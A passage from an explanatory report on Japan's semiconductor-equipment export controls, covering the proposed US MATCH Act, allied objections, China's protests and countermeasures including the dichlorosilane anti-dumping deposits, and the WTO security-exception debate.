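In 2023, Japan's rule took effect 114 days after METI published the draft and 177 days after the January understanding in Washington. At that pace, Japan would miss a 150-day deadline but meet a 240-day one, if it could act by ministerial order again. To get the 60-day extension in the House texts, an ally would have to be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards full alignment. One reason to keep the extension short is that Chinese factories could stockpile machines during the delay.

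After objections from industry, lawmakers also removed the bill's nationwide ban on selling cryogenic etching tools. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make these tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls the change somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the tools.

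Covering whole companies could cost Japan more. According to the senators' announcement, the bill would apply to every chipmaking plant run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including plants making older chips, to which Japanese companies can now freely sell many unlisted tools.

ChinaTalk expects the Act to make American controls almost permanent because a president could no longer lift them alone. But both the April and June House versions would expire after five years.

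### Whether it would slow China

ChinaTalk considers the servicing ban the part of the bill with the largest potential effect, but it may also be the part that Chinese factories could most easily work around. Tokyo Electron and ASML hire many of their field engineers in China or use local subcontractors. If the companies withdrew, Chinese factories could hire those workers to keep servicing the machines.

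Spare parts would be a harder problem. Immersion scanners occasionally need replacement lasers, which may come from a separate company such as Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk argues that it is unclear whether the ban would stop Gigaphoton from delivering them, and that this would depend on how Japan wrote its controls or how strictly Washington enforced its own. The June amendment makes a ban on these deliveries more likely than ChinaTalk suggests, since it names deep ultraviolet light sources among the components for review. Chinese firms might still supply substitutes, and unauthorised parts dealers are common in the industry.

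Given these objections, a sudden halt in Chinese production is unlikely. The ban could still have an effect, because a factory relying on improvised parts and rehired technicians would probably lose output. The shortage would be worst in lithography.

### The allies' response and the bill's progress

The Netherlands has opposed the bill most openly. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the bill went "way too far" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said that if Congress passed it, the Dutch would ask the American administration not to enforce it. He wanted the bill taken out of the defence legislation because its inclusion there had made it much more likely to pass, according to *Roundup* (Xinhua, 2026).

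Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them, and that there was "no leakage" from Europe's own controls, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The second claim does not address the American complaint, because Congress wants to stop trade that allied governments permit, such as Dutch and Japanese companies servicing machines in China.

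Japan has as much reason to object, since Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same demands. Neither Xinhua nor 葉 names a Japanese official among the bill's critics, but that is weak evidence that Japan accepts the bill. Its government may be making its case privately, as it did before the 2023 rule, or letting the Dutch take the risks of a public dispute.

In an earlier attempt to compel allies, the Reagan administration in 1982 ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington gave way within months. ChinaTalk considers the MATCH Act less provocative than that order, because the allies have had years of negotiation and because it threatens particular companies, not a national energy supply. Sjoerdsma disputes the second point, calling the matter one of national interest.

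The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act, and by mid-July senators planned to include the act in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on the senator's website. Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill over its cost and the war with Iran. The administration had not said publicly whether it supported the MATCH Act. When Europeans later raised it, the White House replied only that it was Congress's initiative, a senior European official told 葉's sources.

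The MATCH Act had not become law as of 5 December 2026. 葉 reported that Congress was trying to include it, with a 150-day deadline for allies, in the defence act for fiscal 2027 and hold the final vote before the year-end recess.

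## China's objections and countermeasures

China protested on 31 March 2023, the day Nishimura announced the rule. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that markets and companies' own choices had shaped the world's chip supply chains. She said that turning trade and technology into weapons would benefit no one and would "eventually backfire", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 31, 2023* (2023). She announced no countermeasure and did not mention trade law.

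Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was firmer on April 3 than she had been three days earlier (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on April 3, 2023*, 2023). China had by then formally protested to Japan "at various levels". Mao said that Japanese officials had repeatedly promised not to "cut China out". She put the Japanese chip sector's exports to China at more than $10 billion a year and argued that controls would hurt Japanese companies too. She said China would "act firmly in response rather than sit idly by" if Japan restricted normal cooperation and seriously undermined China's interests, but she did not say how. The China Semiconductor Industry Association also warned of countermeasures that month, the South China Morning Post reported.

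### Nishimura's reply and the Detroit meeting

On 4 April a journalist asked Nishimura about the Chinese protest. He repeated that Japan was not following the United States, had no particular country in mind and was not banning exports. He said Japan enforced its export controls "in a manner consistent with international rules" and would continue to do so. If another country took a measure that was inappropriate under those rules, Japan would respond on the basis of the same rules, according to METI's record. This was probably a warning against retaliation. That evening he was due to lead an online meeting of G7 trade ministers, where he planned to propose cooperation against "economic coercion".

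Nishimura issued the final order on 23 May. China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls and a departure from international trade rules, and urged Japan to drop it at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023).

Three days later Nishimura met the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific trade ministers in Detroit. Wang told him that Japan had ignored China's opposition and the industry's views, and that its controls "seriously violated international economic and trade rules". The quotation is from a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Ip's *On Apec sidelines, China's commerce minister Wang Wentao condemns semiconductor controls*. Wang also complained about a G7 document on economic security that he said targeted China (Zhong, 2023, *China urges Japan to rectify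 actions for better ties*).

METI's account of the meeting (METI, 2023) lists Nishimura's requests that China release a detained Japanese worker, end its import rules on Japanese food and stop favouring domestic products, but does not mention chip controls. Each ministry seems to have published mainly its own demands, so the omission is no reason to doubt that Wang made the charge. However, it leaves no public record of how Nishimura answered the charge at the meeting.

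The two ministers stayed in contact despite the dispute. Wang offered "practical cooperation" in trade, according to Oman Observer's *China urges Japan to halt export restrictions on chips* (2023), and the two agreed to meet regularly. In November 2023 they agreed to set up a Japan-China Export Control Dialogue between their ministries, according to METI's *Minister Nishimura Attends APEC Ministerial Meeting* (2023). By then Nishimura had his own complaint about China's export controls, and he asked Wang to ensure their "appropriate operation".

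### Whether Japan broke trade rules

China and Japan both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, forbids members to restrict exports except through duties, taxes and similar charges. The ban expressly covers export licences. Article I requires each member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to any country.

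China could plausibly argue that Japan had breached both articles. METI can refuse a licence, so the requirement is more than a formality. Exporters can use general bulk licences for 42 destinations, but not for China.

Japan's defence would rest on Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

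- the action concerns nuclear materials;
- it concerns arms, or other goods traded "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- the member takes it in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

*Japan's export control measures on semiconductor equipment violate WTO rules* (2023), a Global Times opinion article by a researcher at the China Institute for WTO Studies, argues that the WTO's security exception should not apply. The researcher accepts that governments may control weapons, and says nobody challenged the Cold War export regime or Wassenaar at the WTO because both dealt with military goods. The article argues that the new controls serve industrial competition, and that China's need for chips in cars and consumer electronics is ordinary commerce. It also says there was no emergency between the two countries, since Japan sold China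 about 42.4 billion yuan of chipmaking equipment in 2022.

The point about an emergency is strong, at least for 2023. The point about military supply is weaker, because the treaty covers indirect supply, and some chips could reach the army even if most go into civilian products. But Japan would need evidence that they do, and CISTEC had told METI that exporters can seldom trace chips to a military use.

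A WTO panel, the body that hears a dispute first, would probably want to see the evidence. The first case on the exception concerned Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel sided with Russia but held that a government's own judgement does not entirely settle the matter, according to Kawase, a Japanese specialist in trade law. *Potential conflict between the WTO system and the security trade control system* (2021), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, notes that this ruling and a later one involving Saudi Arabia both concerned emergencies. The two rulings therefore offer little guidance on military supply, the ground that best fits Nishimura's argument.

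Some Japanese research is close to the Chinese position. *Economic Security in the WTO Agreement*, published by a Japanese government research institute, argues that no restriction on non-military trade should be permissible, even to protect a strategically important industry. That argument does not settle whether a machine that can make chips for both phones and missiles counts as non-military. Wang's charge was arguable, but he presented it as settled when no WTO panel had ruled on it.

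### Complaints in Geneva

China took the matter to the WTO but does not appear to have brought a case against Japan. On 3 and 4 April 2023, it raised the reported January understanding in the Council for Trade in Goods, a committee that discusses members' complaints but does not rule on them. According to Ip, the Chinese representative asked, "Does the agreement exist?" China wanted Japan, the Netherlands and the United States to notify the WTO of any agreement and the resulting measures. It argued that keeping the contents secret went against the organisation's principle of transparency.

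According to Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, Japan replied that it had long applied strict export controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, in line with WTO agreements, to maintain international peace and security. Japan did not answer the question about the agreement. The United States said only that the council was the wrong place to discuss national security.

Global Times' *China lodges lawsuit at WTO against Japan over semiconductor export control measures* (2023) misleadingly presented this exchange as a lawsuit. The formal case China began in December 2022 was against the United States. In July 2023 China returned to the council and asked why three countries had introduced controls on the same sector within such a short time, according to WTTL's *WTO Council for Trade in Goods meeting*. Japan again said its measures complied with the rules.

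China had a better chance of getting a final WTO ruling against Japan than against the United States. The WTO's Appellate Body has stopped functioning, so a losing government can normally block a panel's decision by appealing. But Japan joined an interim arrangement in March 2023 under which members settle appeals by arbitration, and China also belongs to it, according to METI. Beijing may have held back from seeking a ruling because a strict reading of the security exception would also have limited its own export controls, though no Chinese official has given that reason.

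South Korea's earlier WTO complaint about Japanese export controls on three chip materials ended without a ruling. South Korea withdrew it on 23 March 2023, eight days before Nishimura's announcement, as the two governments repaired relations, according to The Korea Times' *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan* (2023). METI relaxed its controls on those materials as part of the settlement.

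### Gallium and germanium

In July 2023 China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licences, citing national security. The requirement took effect on 1 August, nine days after Japan's rule. When Japan, the European Union and five other WTO members objected, China answered that the measures were controls, not a ban, and followed common international practice. Nishimura had defended the Japanese rule in much the same way.

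The timing suggests that China was retaliating, but not only against Japan. The Dutch and American governments were tightening their controls in the same period, and China's licensing requirement affected many countries, including Switzerland, that had no dispute with China over chipmaking equipment. Exporters now needed permission, and the requirement showed Japanese manufacturers how China could respond if the dispute grew.

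### Threats over further controls

When METI proposed more controls in April 2024, China's commerce ministry again accused Japan of stretching the idea of national security and asked it to reconsider, according to TechNode's *China urges Japan to re-evaluate export controls on semiconductors* (2024). *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reported that September, citing anonymous sources, that senior Chinese officials had gone further in private, repeatedly telling Japanese counterparts that China would retaliate severely if Tokyo placed more restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. In public, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it opposed politicising trade and drawing other countries into a technology blockade.

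Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars. In 2010, China had temporarily stopped exporting rare earths to Japan after a clash in disputed waters. Toyota had influence over chip policy as an investor in a new chip complex in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. Leonard and colleagues reported that American officials took the risk of a cutoff seriously enough to work with Tokyo on securing mineral supplies.

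The threat gave Japan another reason not to adopt the servicing ban that Washington wanted. It is hard to tell how much the threat mattered, because Tokyo Electron's income from China was already a reason to refuse.

METI went ahead with other additions to the controls. On 31 January 2025, after METI published its next draft, China's commerce ministry said the plan could disrupt supply chains and normal business between the two countries (Negishi, 2025, *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech*). The ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures" to protect China's interests. An official repeated the warning in April (WorldECR, 2025, *China warns it will counter Japanese export controls*). Neither statement named a countermeasure, and there is no evidence that China cut off mineral supplies when the additions took effect in May.

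China had reason to be cautious, because a serious trade fight could have put deliveries of Japanese machines at risk. Its factories were buying them in large quantities, and Negishi reported that Japanese companies' sales of the machines had reached a record in 2024.

China was also trying to replace foreign machines with its own. The effort began before Japan's rule, but each new control gives Chinese factories another reason to test domestic tools. Japanese companies probably have more to lose from this than ASML does, because Chinese etching and deposition tools are further advanced than Chinese lithography. The shift to domestic tools would also be difficult for China to reverse as part of a settlement, unlike a cut in mineral exports.

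### The dispute over Taiwan

In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, the self-ruled island that China claims. Relations deteriorated, and in 2026 China imposed trade restrictions on Japan that went well beyond its earlier protests over chips.

On 24 February China put 20 Japanese entities on an export control list and another 20 on a watch list. On 29 June it did the same to 40 more. Nobody, Chinese or foreign, may sell Chinese-made dual-use items to an entity on the control list. To sell to an entity on the watch list, Chinese exporters need a special licence, a risk assessment and a written pledge that the goods will not be used for military purposes, according to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026).

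Beijing said it was acting against Japan's "remilitarization" and "new militarism". The June control list includes research centres of Japan's defence ministry. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) notes that the Japanese newspapers Asahi Shimbun and Yomiuri Shimbun connected the June measures to Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. The commerce ministry's published reasons do not mention METI's chip controls, and the organisations named in these reports do not include Tokyo Electron, Screen, Lasertec or Nikon. The Taiwan dispute therefore explains the lists much better than the rule Nishimura issued three years earlier.

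### The deposits on dichlorosilane

The case of dichlorosilane is less clear because it is a chipmaking material. Factories use this silicon compound as a gas in chemical vapour deposition, where it reacts at the surface of a heated wafer and leaves a thin film of silicon, oxide or another material. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chipmaking requires, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026).

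China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation into dichlorosilane from Japan on 7 January 2026, saying Chinese producers had requested it. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. On 7 September, the ministry issued a preliminary finding that Japanese companies were dumping the chemical by margins of 80.8% to 99.2% and harming Chinese producers, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026). From the next day, importers had to leave cash deposits with Chinese customs equal to the same percentages of the imports' value. The suppliers affected include Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane.

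*China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty* (Stan, 2026) describes the deposits as a way to squeeze chip supply through anti-dumping law instead of export controls. But Chinese chip factories bear the immediate cost, since they must pay the deposits or find another supplier. *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS* (Li, 2026) predicts that the measure will push them towards domestic producers. It may therefore serve China's aim of relying less on Japanese suppliers, even if Beijing did not intend it as a response to METI's rule.

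The Associated Press report carried by ABC News lists the investigation among China's measures against Japan since Takaichi's remarks. Neither that report nor the commerce ministry's explanation mentions the 2023 controls. China may have chosen a chip chemical because of the older dispute over those controls, but the timing suggests that the investigation was a response to the remarks about Taiwan. The Chinese producers' complaint may also have had some merit.

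Japan protested and promised to "respond appropriately". In June, METI (2026) had already listed China's Export Control Law among the measures Japan might challenge at the WTO, along with the misuse of trade remedies, which include anti-dumping duties, by China and three other countries. There was no sign of a final ruling on dichlorosilane by 5 December 2026. Anti-dumping investigations normally last up to a year, which would make the decision due by early January 2027, but China's commerce ministry can extend them by six months.
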